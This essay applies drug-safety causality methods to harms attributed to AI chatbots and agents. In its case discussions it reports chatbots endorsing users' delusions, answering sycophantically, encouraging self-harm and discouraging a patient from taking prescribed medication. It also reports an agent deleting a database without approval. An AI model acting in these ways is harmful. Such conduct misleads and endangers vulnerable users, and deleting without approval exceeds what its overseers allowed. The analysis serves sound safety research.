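Most suicides among chatbot users would have happened without the chatbot. The age-adjusted global suicide rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, according to World Health Organization (WHO) data cited in IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). At a rate of 9 per 100,000, about 108,000 of a chatbot's 1.2 billion users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

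Suppose the chatbot causes one extra suicide per million users, a risk about as rare as SJS/TEN. The resulting 1,200 deaths a year would be terrible, but they would raise the total by only 1.1%.

If researchers knew the expected number of deaths exactly, they could detect 1,200 extra, because random variation around 108,000 is typically only about 330 in either direction. But they don't know that number to within 1%. Between 2019 and 2021 the global suicide rate fell from 9.0 to 8.9 per 100,000, a change of one per million, the same size as the effect in the example. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* explains that 97 of the 183 countries it covers, which account for about 61% of the world's suicides, lack good enough death records, so their suicide rates have to be estimated with models. Officials also record some suicides as accidents or deaths of undetermined intent.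 And a chatbot's users differ from the world's population in age, income and country.

If an investigator knows only that the dead person used the chatbot, the case against it is weak. On the same numbers, the chatbot caused 1,200 of 109,200 deaths, so the chance that it caused any particular one is 1.1%. For a patient with TEN, before the doctor has asked any questions, the chance that a drug was responsible is about 80% on Canhão and colleagues' figures.

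A transcript can raise that 1.1% a great deal. If the chatbot encouraged suicide in 90% of the deaths it caused, there would be 1,080 such transcripts. But it will also have written something similar to some people who would have died anyway. How much a transcript raises the 1.1% depends on how often that happened, and nobody seems to have published that number.

| Share of the other 108,000 who also received encouragement | Number of people | Chance that the chatbot caused a death where the transcript contains encouragement |
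|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 108 | 91% |
| 1% | 1,080 | 50% |
| 10% | 10,800 | 9% |

The more often a chatbot encourages suicidal people to harm themselves, the weaker that encouragement is as evidence that the chatbot caused the harm in any one case, although the chatbot is clearly a worse product. Such encouragement may not be very rare. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey in which 14.7% of 3,466 US adolescents said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That figure depends on what the teenagers remembered and what they counted as encouragement.

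If a log shows that an agent gave the command to delete a database without a person's approval, one case is enough to establish that the agent caused the deletion, because such events, like mistaken bans by automated moderation systems, have almost no background rate. But databases also disappear because of human mistakes and hardware faults. If a company kept no log and knows only that its data vanished while an agent was running, it has to judge how likely it is that the timing was a coincidence.

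### What the clinical evidence establishes

Transcripts prove that chatbots have endorsed delusions and advised ill people against treatment, but it is much less certain that the chatbots made those people ill. According to *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), as of June 2026 no reported case had established that talking to an AI system caused a person's delusions.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a positive rechallenge, a case from San Francisco. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis used GPT-4o after a long stretch without sleep and came to believe that her dead brother had left a digital version of himself for her to find. The chatbot warned her that it could not replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Her delusions cleared up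 in hospital but returned three months later, after she had gone back to ChatGPT.

The relapse is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused her psychosis, because a drug she was taking scores slightly higher on the Naranjo scale. If she did not use ChatGPT in hospital, it would get two points because the psychosis followed its use, one because she improved without it, two because the psychosis came back, and one for objective evidence of the illness, and would lose one for other possible causes. The total of 5 counts as "probable". But her doctors had also stopped and then restarted methylphenidate, a stimulant that can cause psychosis. It would get the same points plus one for earlier reports, and the total of 6 is also "probable". She had also lost sleep before both episodes and stopped taking her antipsychotic before the second.

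The second exposure was to a different product, because ChatGPT had automatically upgraded her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". If the psychosis returned even though the chatbot was less compliant, the other causes look somewhat more important.

A British case has a better transcript and a more obvious alternative explanation. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who had taken psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol and then slept about five hours in six nights. He thought his brain had been perfected. GPT-4o told him he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment" and suggested ways to publicise his revelations. It also gave some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan.

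His care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT", which was a kind of dechallenge. He recovered, but he had also stopped taking drugs, started sleeping and taken an antipsychotic for part of the time. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of the psychosis and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

The evidence is stronger that the chatbot caused a narrower harm, the man's refusal of the antipsychotic olanzapine in the emergency department. He said the chatbot's advice had influenced him, and the transcript confirms that it had discouraged him from taking the drug. He might have refused anyway, since people with mania often do not think they are ill. Still, investigators will probably get further by asking whether a chatbot caused a particular decision than by asking whether it caused a whole illness.

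Larger studies have similar difficulties. Augustin and colleagues summarise an analysis by Moore and colleagues of 391,562 messages from 19 people's conversations involving delusions. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering or agreeable, and people tended to continue talking after a chatbot endorsed a delusion. The analysis cannot show that sycophancy caused anyone's delusions without similar logs from heavy users who stayed well. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential for distorting the user's sense of reality in fewer than one in 1,000, but they did not measure whether users became ill.

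PsyPost reports that Danish researchers instead searched medical records for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, covering more than ten million notes written between September 2022 and June 2025 about nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. In several cases, according to Aarhus University's *New research*, chatbot use "appears to have had negative consequences", mostly by worsening delusions. The search could find cases that nobody had filed a report on, but only if staff had asked about chatbots and written down the answer. In NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, says that greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the rise in such notes.

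The OECD's incident monitor presents this cautious finding as a stronger one. In OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), the automated explanation for listing the study as an incident states that chatbot use "has directly led" to worsening conditions and even suicides. A count of AI-caused deaths based on such labels would depend on how a language model worded them.

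### Lawsuits and the companies' replies

Lawsuits have made more transcripts public than medical journals have, but they have established little about cause. As of 1 December 2026, families were still pursuing their cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, agreed in January 2026 to settle suits over teenagers' suicides and mental health, but a settlement usually shows only that both sides preferred it to a trial.

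The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, allege that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. OpenAI replied in court that his full chat history shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it.

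Both facts are relevant, but neither rules out that the chatbot contributed to his death. A history of suicidal thoughts raises the chance that he would have died anyway, just as HIV raises the background rate of TEN, but it may also have made him more susceptible to encouragement. A harmful reply could still have contributed even if the chatbot also gave a hundred good ones, so investigators need to know what it wrote between the good replies and how he responded.

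The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, told KQED that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. Before he died, Mathias wrote "the flourishing mind suffers" on the back of a painting. The match suggests that the conversations and his thinking were connected. A complete transcript should show who used the words first, which would help establish whether ChatGPT influenced his thinking or the reverse.

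Many plaintiffs were already ill or in distress. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man with bipolar disorder alleges ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports a similar allegation by a Canadian mother. In cases like these, the question is whether the chatbot made an existing danger worse, and diagnosis and timing alone are not enough to tell.

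The number of lawsuits is also a poor guide. On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI over a variety of alleged offences. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states coordinated, shared lawyers and used long identical passages. These eight complaints are closer to duplicate reports than to eight doctors independently noticing the same reaction. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* warns that press coverage of such cases often rests on what relatives or journalists believed about the chatbot's role.

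### People in distress and harms prevented

Just as people may take ibuprofen for the first symptoms of SJS/TEN, people who already feel suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is free, private and always available. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 people and found that daily users of generative AI had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. This could mean that AI use makes people depressed, that depressed people use AI more, or both. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large study that followed people over time, in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. This supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

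Even slight selection of this kind could account for more suicides than the chatbot caused in the earlier example. If distressed people's preference for the chatbot made its users' background suicide rate 2% higher than the general population's, the users would have 2,160 more suicides a year than expected. A researcher could easily blame the chatbot for all of these deaths, although it caused only the 1,200 others in the example.

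Chatbots may also prevent suicides. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* studied a mental health chatbot that looks for signs of suicide risk and refers users to clinicians. General-purpose chatbots also direct people to crisis lines. Incident databases record harms, but they will rarely include someone who decides not to die after such a conversation.

If a chatbot caused 1,200 suicides a year and prevented 2,000, a perfect population study would find 800 fewer deaths. A regulator who looked only at that total might conclude that the chatbot was harmless, even though it had caused 1,200 deaths, perhaps through a fault that the provider could fix without losing the benefit. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a full analysis must subtract the harms a system prevents. That is right for deciding whether a product should stay on the market, but it doesn't help in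 judging whether the product caused a particular death. Assessors judging whether allopurinol caused a case of TEN don't lower the drug's causality score because it has relieved thousands of people's gout.

### What a causality scale for AI would contain

There is no agreed scale for judging whether an AI system caused a harm, and no agreed list of cases to apply one to. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that "AI-associated psychosis" is a description, not an established diagnosis. Definitions of an AI incident also differ in the causal link they require. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares the AI Incident Database, which requires only that an AI system be "implicated" in an alleged harm, with the EU AI Act, which requires a serious incident to "directly or indirectly" lead to the harm.

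The looser wording is better for collecting reports, since a drug report also requires only suspicion. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes a flowchart that first discards incidents not caused by AI and only later checks whether the rest share a root cause. If reviewers applied the first step strictly, they would discard suicides in which the AI's role was uncertain one at a time, and never notice that a dozen of them involved the same model version.

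Published proposals already cover much of what a case record would need:

| Part of the record | What it should contain | Existing proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The case | Who was at risk, what exposed them, what counts as the harm, and over what period | Mengesha and colleagues' framework for monitoring questions |
| The system | Logs, model version, settings and tools; also memory and customer instructions | *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* |
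| The person's use | Hours of use, attachment to the chatbot, lost sleep, and beliefs shared only with it | Augustin and colleagues' questions for clinicians |
| The chatbot's role in a psychosis | Whether it set off new symptoms, worsened old ones, helped to write a harmful story, or was merely what the delusion was about | Flathers and colleagues' typology, as summarised by Augustin and colleagues |
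| Intended use or misuse | What the provider offers the system for, and who departed from that | *Whose Risks Count?* |

*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* would have clinicians ask about much the same things as Augustin and colleagues, including why a patient uses AI and how it affects daily life. None of these proposals grades how likely it is that the system caused the harm. A workable scale would probably need two grades, because the evidence about what the system did is often so much better than the evidence about its effect:

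| Grade | Did the system produce the output or action? | Did that output or action lead to the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | A complete log from a reliable source shows it | The action was itself the harm, such as a deletion |
| Probable | A partial log shows it, and replays on the same version produce it | The person did something specific that the system had proposed, had not planned it before, and had no equally good reason to do it |
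| Possible | Only the user's account exists, but replays produce something similar | The output encouraged the harm, but illness, drugs or events could explain it |
| Unlikely | A complete log contradicts the claim | The person had already decided, or the harm began before the output |

The agent that deleted the database would be rated "certain" on both grades. For the woman who wrote to a chatbot for eight months, a transcript might make the grade for what the chatbot wrote "certain" and leave the grade for its effect at "possible". In the bromide case, what ChatGPT wrote would be rated "possible", and its effect would be rated "probable" if ChatGPT did suggest bromide as a food.

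A single combined grade would hide these differences, which affect how a provider can respond. If a chatbot certainly encouraged a suicidal user, the provider can fix it without waiting for proof that the encouragement caused her death. The scale also leaves out the product's reputation, which can raise a case from "possible" to "probable" under ALDEN. Reviewers could record earlier cases separately, so that the first and fiftieth deaths reported for a chatbot would get the same grade on the same evidence.

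## Counting exposure: patients treated and AI systems used

Even after showing that a product has caused a harm, researchers need to know its exposure, meaning how much people used it, to estimate the risk. Pharmacies, insurers and health services keep exposure records for prescription drugs, and none of them makes the drugs. For AI systems, the provider has the best records and decides what to publish.

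### Packs, prescriptions and patients

Sales are the crudest measure of a drug's use. Analysts can convert packs sold into days of treatment by assuming a standard dose, but sales don't show how many people took the drug. Suppose a company sells 12 million packs in a year, each enough for a month. One million people could have started the drug in January and taken it all year, or 12 million people could have taken it for a month each. If one new user in 10,000 develops SJS/TEN, there would be 100 cases in the first group and 1,200 in the second. If the million people had all started years earlier, there might be almost none, because the reaction nearly always begins within eight weeks of starting the drug.

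Prescription and pharmacy records are better because they usually show who received the drug and when they first received it. Insurance claims add diagnoses and hospital stays, so researchers can count users and cases in the same population. Full health records also contain doctors' notes, which researchers can use to check each diagnosis, but none of these records prove that the patient took the drug.

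Dividing spontaneous reports by sales gives a reporting rate, which can differ greatly from the actual risk. For example, a drug might have ten reports of SJS/TEN and a million one-month packs sold. If doctors reported every case and each user took one pack, the risk is 0.1 per 10,000 users. If doctors reported one case in ten and each user took 12 packs, there were 100 cases among about 83,000 users, and the risk is 12 per 10,000, which is 120 times as high. Some of the reported reactions may also have had another cause.

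### SJS/TEN among Clalit's patients

Israel has unusually good data for counting exposure. Clalit Health Services, a non-profit that insures and treats 4.7 million people, about 53% of the population, links their records of prescriptions, diagnoses and hospital stays. Researchers searched those records for adults diagnosed with SJS/TEN between January 2008 and June 2019, using both diagnosis codes and the names of the disease. They found 173 patients but kept only 87 after reading the hospital letters, so an automatic count would have been about twice as high. Of the 87, 19 had only a probable diagnosis. Most of the rejected patients had a different skin condition, often erythema multiforme.

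The researchers then divided the cases linked to each drug by the number of adults who had collected that drug for the first time since 2002, when full electronic records began.

| Drug | Cases linked to it | New users | Cases per 10,000 new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenytoin | 8 | 22,458 | 3.56 |
| Lamotrigine | 9 | 31,954 | 2.82 |
| Allopurinol | 11 | 100,141 | 1.10 |
| Carbamazepine | 2 | 61,789 | 0.32 |
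| Co-trimoxazole | 4 | 153,670 | 0.26 |
| Amoxicillin | 6 | 2,190,927 | 0.03 |

Allopurinol had the most cases, but a new user's risk was more than three times as high with phenytoin. Amoxicillin had nearly as many cases as phenytoin but almost 100 times as many new users. Ranking these drugs by case counts alone would have put them in the wrong order of risk.

The rates in the table are also far higher than the incidence in the population. The 87 cases amount to about 2.8 per million adults per year, whereas allopurinol's rate is 110 per million new users. Comparing them requires a common period, because the first rate is per year and the second is per new user. Over eight weeks, the average adult's risk is about 0.43 per million. If all 11 allopurinol patients fell ill within eight weeks of starting the drug, a new user was roughly 250 times as likely as the average adult to develop SJS/TEN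 in that time.

With so few cases, most of the rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are about 1.5 to 7.0 per 10,000 for phenytoin and 1.3 to 5.4 for lamotrigine, so the data can't establish which is riskier. Pralatrexate, a cancer drug, had the highest rate in the study, 385 per 10,000, but that rate came from one case among 26 new users, and the drug was an unlikely cause according to that patient's ALDEN score.

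Sixteen patients are each counted under two or three drugs because the hospital had not identified a single cause, so the table attributes some cases to drugs that did not cause them. Amoxicillin's average ALDEN score was only 3, which means it was a "possible" cause. The researchers could not calculate rates for ibuprofen, which Israelis can buy without a prescription, or for antibiotics given in hospital, because Clalit's searchable data omitted both.

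British general practice records gave similar rates for phenytoin (4.59 per 10,000) and lamotrigine (4.42), but the rate for carbamazepine was 2.38, more than seven times the Israeli figure. The Israeli figure is based on two patients, which may explain most of the difference.

### Which unit to count

New users are the right denominator for SJS/TEN because most of the danger comes in the first weeks. Dividing by years of treatment instead can make the safer drug look more dangerous. If each new user of the antibiotic amoxicillin took a single one-week course and each new user of the epilepsy drug lamotrigine stayed on it for three years, Clalit's patients would have spent about 42,000 years on amoxicillin and 96,000 on lamotrigine. Amoxicillin would then have 1.4 cases per 10,000 years of treatment and lamotrigine 0.9, although a person who starts lamotrigine runs about 100 times the risk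 of a person who starts amoxicillin.

AI systems offer an even wider choice of units, among them users, conversations, messages, hours of use and, for agents, hours of work or single actions. OpenAI has published one set of figures in two units. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of weekly users, and the share of messages, that showed possible signs of three problems:

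| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

Suicidal intent and emotional attachment are equally common among users, but 1.7 times as many messages show suicidal intent as emotional attachment. This is partly because the message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs and passing thoughts, while the user figure includes only explicit signs of planning or intent.

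The choice of unit can also reverse a comparison between companies, so that each could truthfully advertise itself as the safer one. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT, then at 900 million weekly users, had six times as many visits and sessions as the next largest AI app but only four times as much total time spent. If ChatGPT had five times as many harmful incidents as that rival, its rate per session would be 5/6 of the rival's, or 17% lower, but its rate per hour would be 5/4 of the rival's, or 25% higher.

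For agents the gap between units can be wider still, because one user may set an agent to work for a minute or for a week. Consider two invented coding agents that sometimes delete files by mistake:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken deletions in a year | 10 | 8 |
| Users | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Hours of work | 1 million | 2 million |
| Actions | 200 million | 100 million |
| Deletions per 100,000 users | 10 | 16 |
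| Deletions per million hours | 10 | 4 |
| Deletions per 100 million actions | 5 | 8 |

Agent B is worse per user and per action but much better per hour. The number of actions is also easy to manipulate. If the developer made Agent A split each task into twice as many steps, its rate per action would halve, but customers would lose just as many files.

The best unit depends on how the harm happens and who will use the rate. If a single bad answer can poison someone, as ChatGPT's advice may have done in the bromide case, a sensible denominator is the number of messages asking for that kind of advice. For delusions that build up over weeks, the useful figures are the number of people and the time each spends with the chatbot. A person deciding whether to use a product will care most about the risk per user, while an engineer looking for a fault may prefer the rate per action.

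Averages can hide the people most at risk. OpenAI's first report on teenagers found that they used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and that under 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters story. If a harm affected ten teenagers in every million, all of them among those with such long sessions, the rate in that group would be at least 500 per million.

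The denominator should also leave out people who could not have suffered the harm. *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that ChatGPT has over 1.2 billion weekly users, while ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's agents for office work and programming, have over 35 million between them. A hundred serious accidents a year with these agents would be 0.08 per million ChatGPT users but 2.9 per million users of the agents.

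### Who has the usage figures

A provider's servers handle every message, so its logs can show almost all use of its product, including the time, the account, the model version and usually the text. Staff can read at least some of that text. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people working on OpenAI's models were reading real prompts, some containing sensitive personal information.

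A company can hold logs without knowing what is in them. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. Some text may also not be kept. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's September conference, lists a new service that runs safety checks without storing content. OpenAI might still be able to count conversations on such a service, but nobody could reread them after a harm came to light.

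The logs also count accounts rather than people, and one person may have several accounts or a family may share one. They record nothing after the user closes the app. Clalit could compare prescriptions with hospital admissions because it held both. An AI provider has detailed records of exposure but almost none of what happened to people afterwards. Hospitals and coroners record those outcomes, but they seldom know whether the person used a chatbot.

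Outsiders have to rely on the usage figures that providers release. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) draws on Signals, a collection of aggregated figures about how people use ChatGPT. It covers only individual plans, not companies' accounts, and such totals cannot be matched to particular injuries.

Some outsiders create their own exposure by testing AI systems. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* used more than 4,000 prompts. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, without triggering any alerts. OpenAI replied that parental controls can take hours to become active and that most of these tests may have ended before then, 凤凰网科技 reports. The institute answered that some accounts had been linked long enough for the controls to be active.

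The denominator in such a test is the number of prompts the testers chose to write. If 100 of 4,000 prompts written to provoke harmful replies succeeded, the failure rate in the test would be 2.5%. To estimate the risk to teenagers from that rate, someone would need to know how often teenagers write similar prompts, and that information is in OpenAI's logs.

### One in a million at ChatGPT's scale

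OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a total of 1.2 billion weekly users. If one or two users per million suffered a certain serious harm each year, about the rate of SJS/TEN in the general population, there would be 1,200 to 2,400 cases a year.

The share of these cases that would be reported is unknown. If we assume it is the same 4 to 10% that Mittmann and colleagues calculated for TEN in Canada, there would be between 48 (4% of 1,200) and 240 (10% of 2,400) reports a year.

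The Canadian fraction comes from doctors who were treating an unmistakable disease and had an official form for reporting it. Chatbot reports have neither advantage, so their true fraction could easily be much lower. The table adds a guessed fraction of 0.1% and the same calculation for OpenAI's agents.

| Product | Weekly users | Cases a year at 1–2 per million | Reports if 4–10% are reported | Reports if 0.1% are reported |
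|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | 1,200–2,400 | 48–240 | 1–2 |
| ChatGPT Work and Codex | 35 million | 35–70 | 1–7 | Fewer than 0.1 |

With the Canadian fraction, ChatGPT has so many users that even a one-in-a-million harm would be fairly easy to notice, provided that the harm seldom happens without a chatbot and that the reports reach one place. Forty-eight reports is far more than the three or four that can start a drug investigation. Forty-eight reports of suicide would establish much less, since about 108,000 users would die by suicide in a year anyway. A regulator might wait a year for a single report of such a harm from the agents.

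The 1.2 billion is only a rough denominator for a yearly rate. Somebody who opens ChatGPT once a month is missing from most weekly totals, so more than 1.2 billion people must use it over a year, and the number of cases would be higher too.

A risk of one or two per million is also very low for a product. If a chatbot harmed its users as often as allopurinol harmed Clalit's new users, it would injure 132,000 people. Regulators accept that risk from allopurinol because it treats a painful disease and doctors know to watch for a rash, but they might not accept it from a chatbot.

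### News reports and collision records for self-driving cars

California has a rare official count of both harm and exposure for one kind of AI, self-driving cars. Companies that test these cars on the state's public roads must report each collision within ten days and their total autonomous mileage every year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues used these records to find out how well incidents gathered from the news track the real number of collisions.

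Abraham and colleagues took 75 incidents involving self-driving cars from the AI Incident Database, based on 565 reports and dating from July 2014 to February 2025. For the period from January 2019, they compared the monthly number of incidents, which never exceeded four, with the monthly number of officially recorded collisions, which reached 22. The correlation was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so changes in one series accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Because news reports often arrive late, they also tried shifting one series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with a shift of two months, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

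Next they sorted every month into one of six phases that they had adapted from the study of epidemics, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". They did this once with the news incidents and once with the official collisions. The two versions agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Kappa was 0.062, or almost no agreement beyond chance. They also used software to look for months in which each series abruptly changed level. It found three in the news data and five in the official data, only two of them in the same month. (They describe the period as 85 months, although January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74.)

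The comparison is a little unfair to the journalists. The news series included some incidents outside California and some in which a human was supervising a Tesla, so the two series would have differed even if newspapers had covered every Californian collision. Reporters may also follow serious crashes more closely than minor ones, and the official totals combine the two. Still, nobody could have worked out from the news incidents alone how the number of collisions was changing.

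Between December 2020 and November 2024, the period with mileage figures, the monthly number of incidents hardly changed, but the number per million miles fell by about 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. Their data fit that explanation but don't prove that the cars became safer. The p-value for the decline is 0.274, so a trend at least this strong would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time if the rate had not changed. If newspapers became less likely to report minor crashes during those years, the rate would also have fallen with no improvement in the driving.

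Abraham and colleagues suggest that expert panels could make up for missing denominators. As a demonstration, they read the incident reports without the official data and picked out the arrival of Waymo's cars in 2016, the expansion of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after a crash in October 2023. These dates matched some of the important changes in the collision record. But Abraham and colleagues already knew the industry's history, and a fair test would need experts who did not.

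Nobody has to report deepfakes, so the paper needed a substitute for exposure. It used the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that programmers had given eight deepfake projects on the software site GitHub, and halved each star's weight every 24 months. The number of stars shows how popular a tool is with programmers, but it may have little to do with how many fake videos people make or how many victims see one.

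### Chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate exposure from harm for a chatbot. No state agency collects data on either. They defined exposure as the number of conversations in which American users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and harm as a reply that encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

Matching entries rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025 in the AI Incident Database, and from eight to 77 in the OECD's monitor. These counts alone would have suggested a rapidly growing danger, but after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories from the OECD's entries, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

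For a better estimate, they started with the number of weekly ChatGPT users, which was 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. They used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale this up to all chatbots, and took 18% as the American share. To estimate the number of relevant conversations, they applied OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Finally, they used OpenAI's published tests of successive models to estimate the share of bad replies.

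| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US weekly users of all chatbots | 34 million in January | 243 million by December |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Assumed share of harmful replies | 60% | 60% to July, 20% in August and September, 8% from October |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Exposure roughly tripled, while harmful replies rose by a factor of about 1.7. More people received a harmful reply in 2025 than in 2024, but harm per conversation fell to 1.7/3, or about 0.57 of its former level. Mengesha and colleagues print the fraction upside down, as 3/1.7, but give almost the right answer, 0.55. They call this trend "mitigating", meaning that each use is becoming safer while the number of people exposed grows.

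The "mitigating" label is uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each estimate of harm could be wrong by a factor of two and each estimate of exposure by a factor of 1.5. Under those assumptions, "mitigating" had a 58.6% probability, with a 31.6% chance that the trend was too unclear to classify and a 9.8% chance that harm per conversation had risen.

The calculation depends heavily on OpenAI's 0.15%, a single measurement from October 2025. Mengesha and colleagues applied it to every month of both years and to every chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers, such as Character.AI. The tripling of exposure therefore reflects only growth in the number of users. If only 0.10% of users had shown such signs in 2024, exposure would have grown 4.5-fold.

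The fall in harm per conversation, however, barely depends on the 0.15%, because that percentage multiplies both the harmful conversations and the total, and so cancels out. If the figure for 2024 had been 0.10%, there would have been about 2.7 million conversations, 1.6 million of them harmful, and the harmful share would still have been 60%. The improvement comes almost entirely from the assumed shares of bad replies, which deserve more scrutiny than the 0.15%.

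Those shares came from tests for which OpenAI deliberately chose examples likely to cause failures, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. If chatbots replied badly in 6% of ordinary conversations in 2024 instead of 60%, they gave 240,000 harmful replies that year, not 2.4 million. OpenAI also counts any reply that falls short of its own standards as a failure. A reply that showed sympathy but omitted a crisis line might fail even if it encouraged nothing harmful.

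The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Going from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%, but when clinicians compared the October version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o on hard conversations about suicide, they found 52% fewer undesired answers. If the share of bad answers fell by only 52%, from August 2025 onwards, harm per conversation in 2025 would have been about 0.7 of its 2024 level. It would also have been about 0.7 if ChatGPT had improved as much as Mengesha and colleagues assumed and the other chatbots had not improved at all. Harm per conversation would still have fallen under either change, but it might not have fallen under both combined with a few other errors.

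Mengesha and colleagues also tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams but could not classify either. Attackers don't publish how often they try, and failed attempts rarely leave a record.

### What the 0.15% measures

At 1.2 billion weekly users, 0.15% is 1.8 million people a week. This estimates how many people wrote something that suggested they might be planning or intending suicide, not how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of them would have felt the same without a chatbot, and some may have received help from it.

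Very few of the people flagged die by suicide. Even if every one of the roughly 108,000 suicides expected among ChatGPT's users each year followed a flagged conversation in the same week, there would be about one death for every 870 people flagged. Multiplying the weekly figure of 1.8 million by 52 would not give the number of people affected in a year, because the same person may be flagged in more than one week.

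Some of the flagged users may not have been suicidal. OpenAI says its system has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. When a condition is this rare, even a small error rate can make many of the flags false. Suppose that 0.10% of users are at risk, and that the system catches 80% of them, misses the other 20%, and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users in total, and nearly half of those would be false alarms.

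OpenAI describes its figures as initial estimates that "may change materially" as its definitions and methods improve. A better detector could therefore raise or lower the next year's percentage even if the users had not changed. Similarly, Israeli hospitals had no separate diagnosis code for SJS/TEN before 2008, and the low numbers in the first years of the Clalit study may partly reflect doctors getting used to the new code. The Clalit researchers could at least use hospital letters to check who had had the disease. OpenAI could reread a sample of conversations to check its detector, but the text would seldom show what the user did next.

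## From suspicion to confirmed risk and corrective action

Regulators usually add SJS/TEN to a drug's label because of case reports, without waiting for a study that measures the risk. Such studies came later for the best-known causes. They cleared some suspected drugs and led to a test that identifies many of the patients in danger from carbamazepine before they take it. The provider of an online AI system can correct a fault much faster than a drug company can, but outsiders have few ways to check whether the provider found the right fault or whether the correction worked.

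### What prompts a new warning

Phan, Muñoz and colleagues, in *Serious cutaneous adverse reaction related labeling changes*, examined 63 drugs whose US labels gained or changed a warning about SJS/TEN between 2016 and 2020. Of these labels, 53 had not mentioned the disease at approval. Two reviewers searched the FDA's internal files for what first prompted each change. Case reports prompted 42 changes and published papers prompted another 14. Most of those papers also described individual patients. Only one change began with an observational study, and none with a clinical study carried out after approval.

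The median change came 14 years after approval if the FDA initiated it and 17 years if the company did. Suppose 100,000 people start a drug each year and one in 10,000 develops SJS/TEN. In 14 years without a warning, there would be 140 cases and, at the overall death rate of 25%, about 35 deaths. An earlier warning would have led some doctors to choose another drug or stop this one sooner, though it would not have prevented all the deaths.

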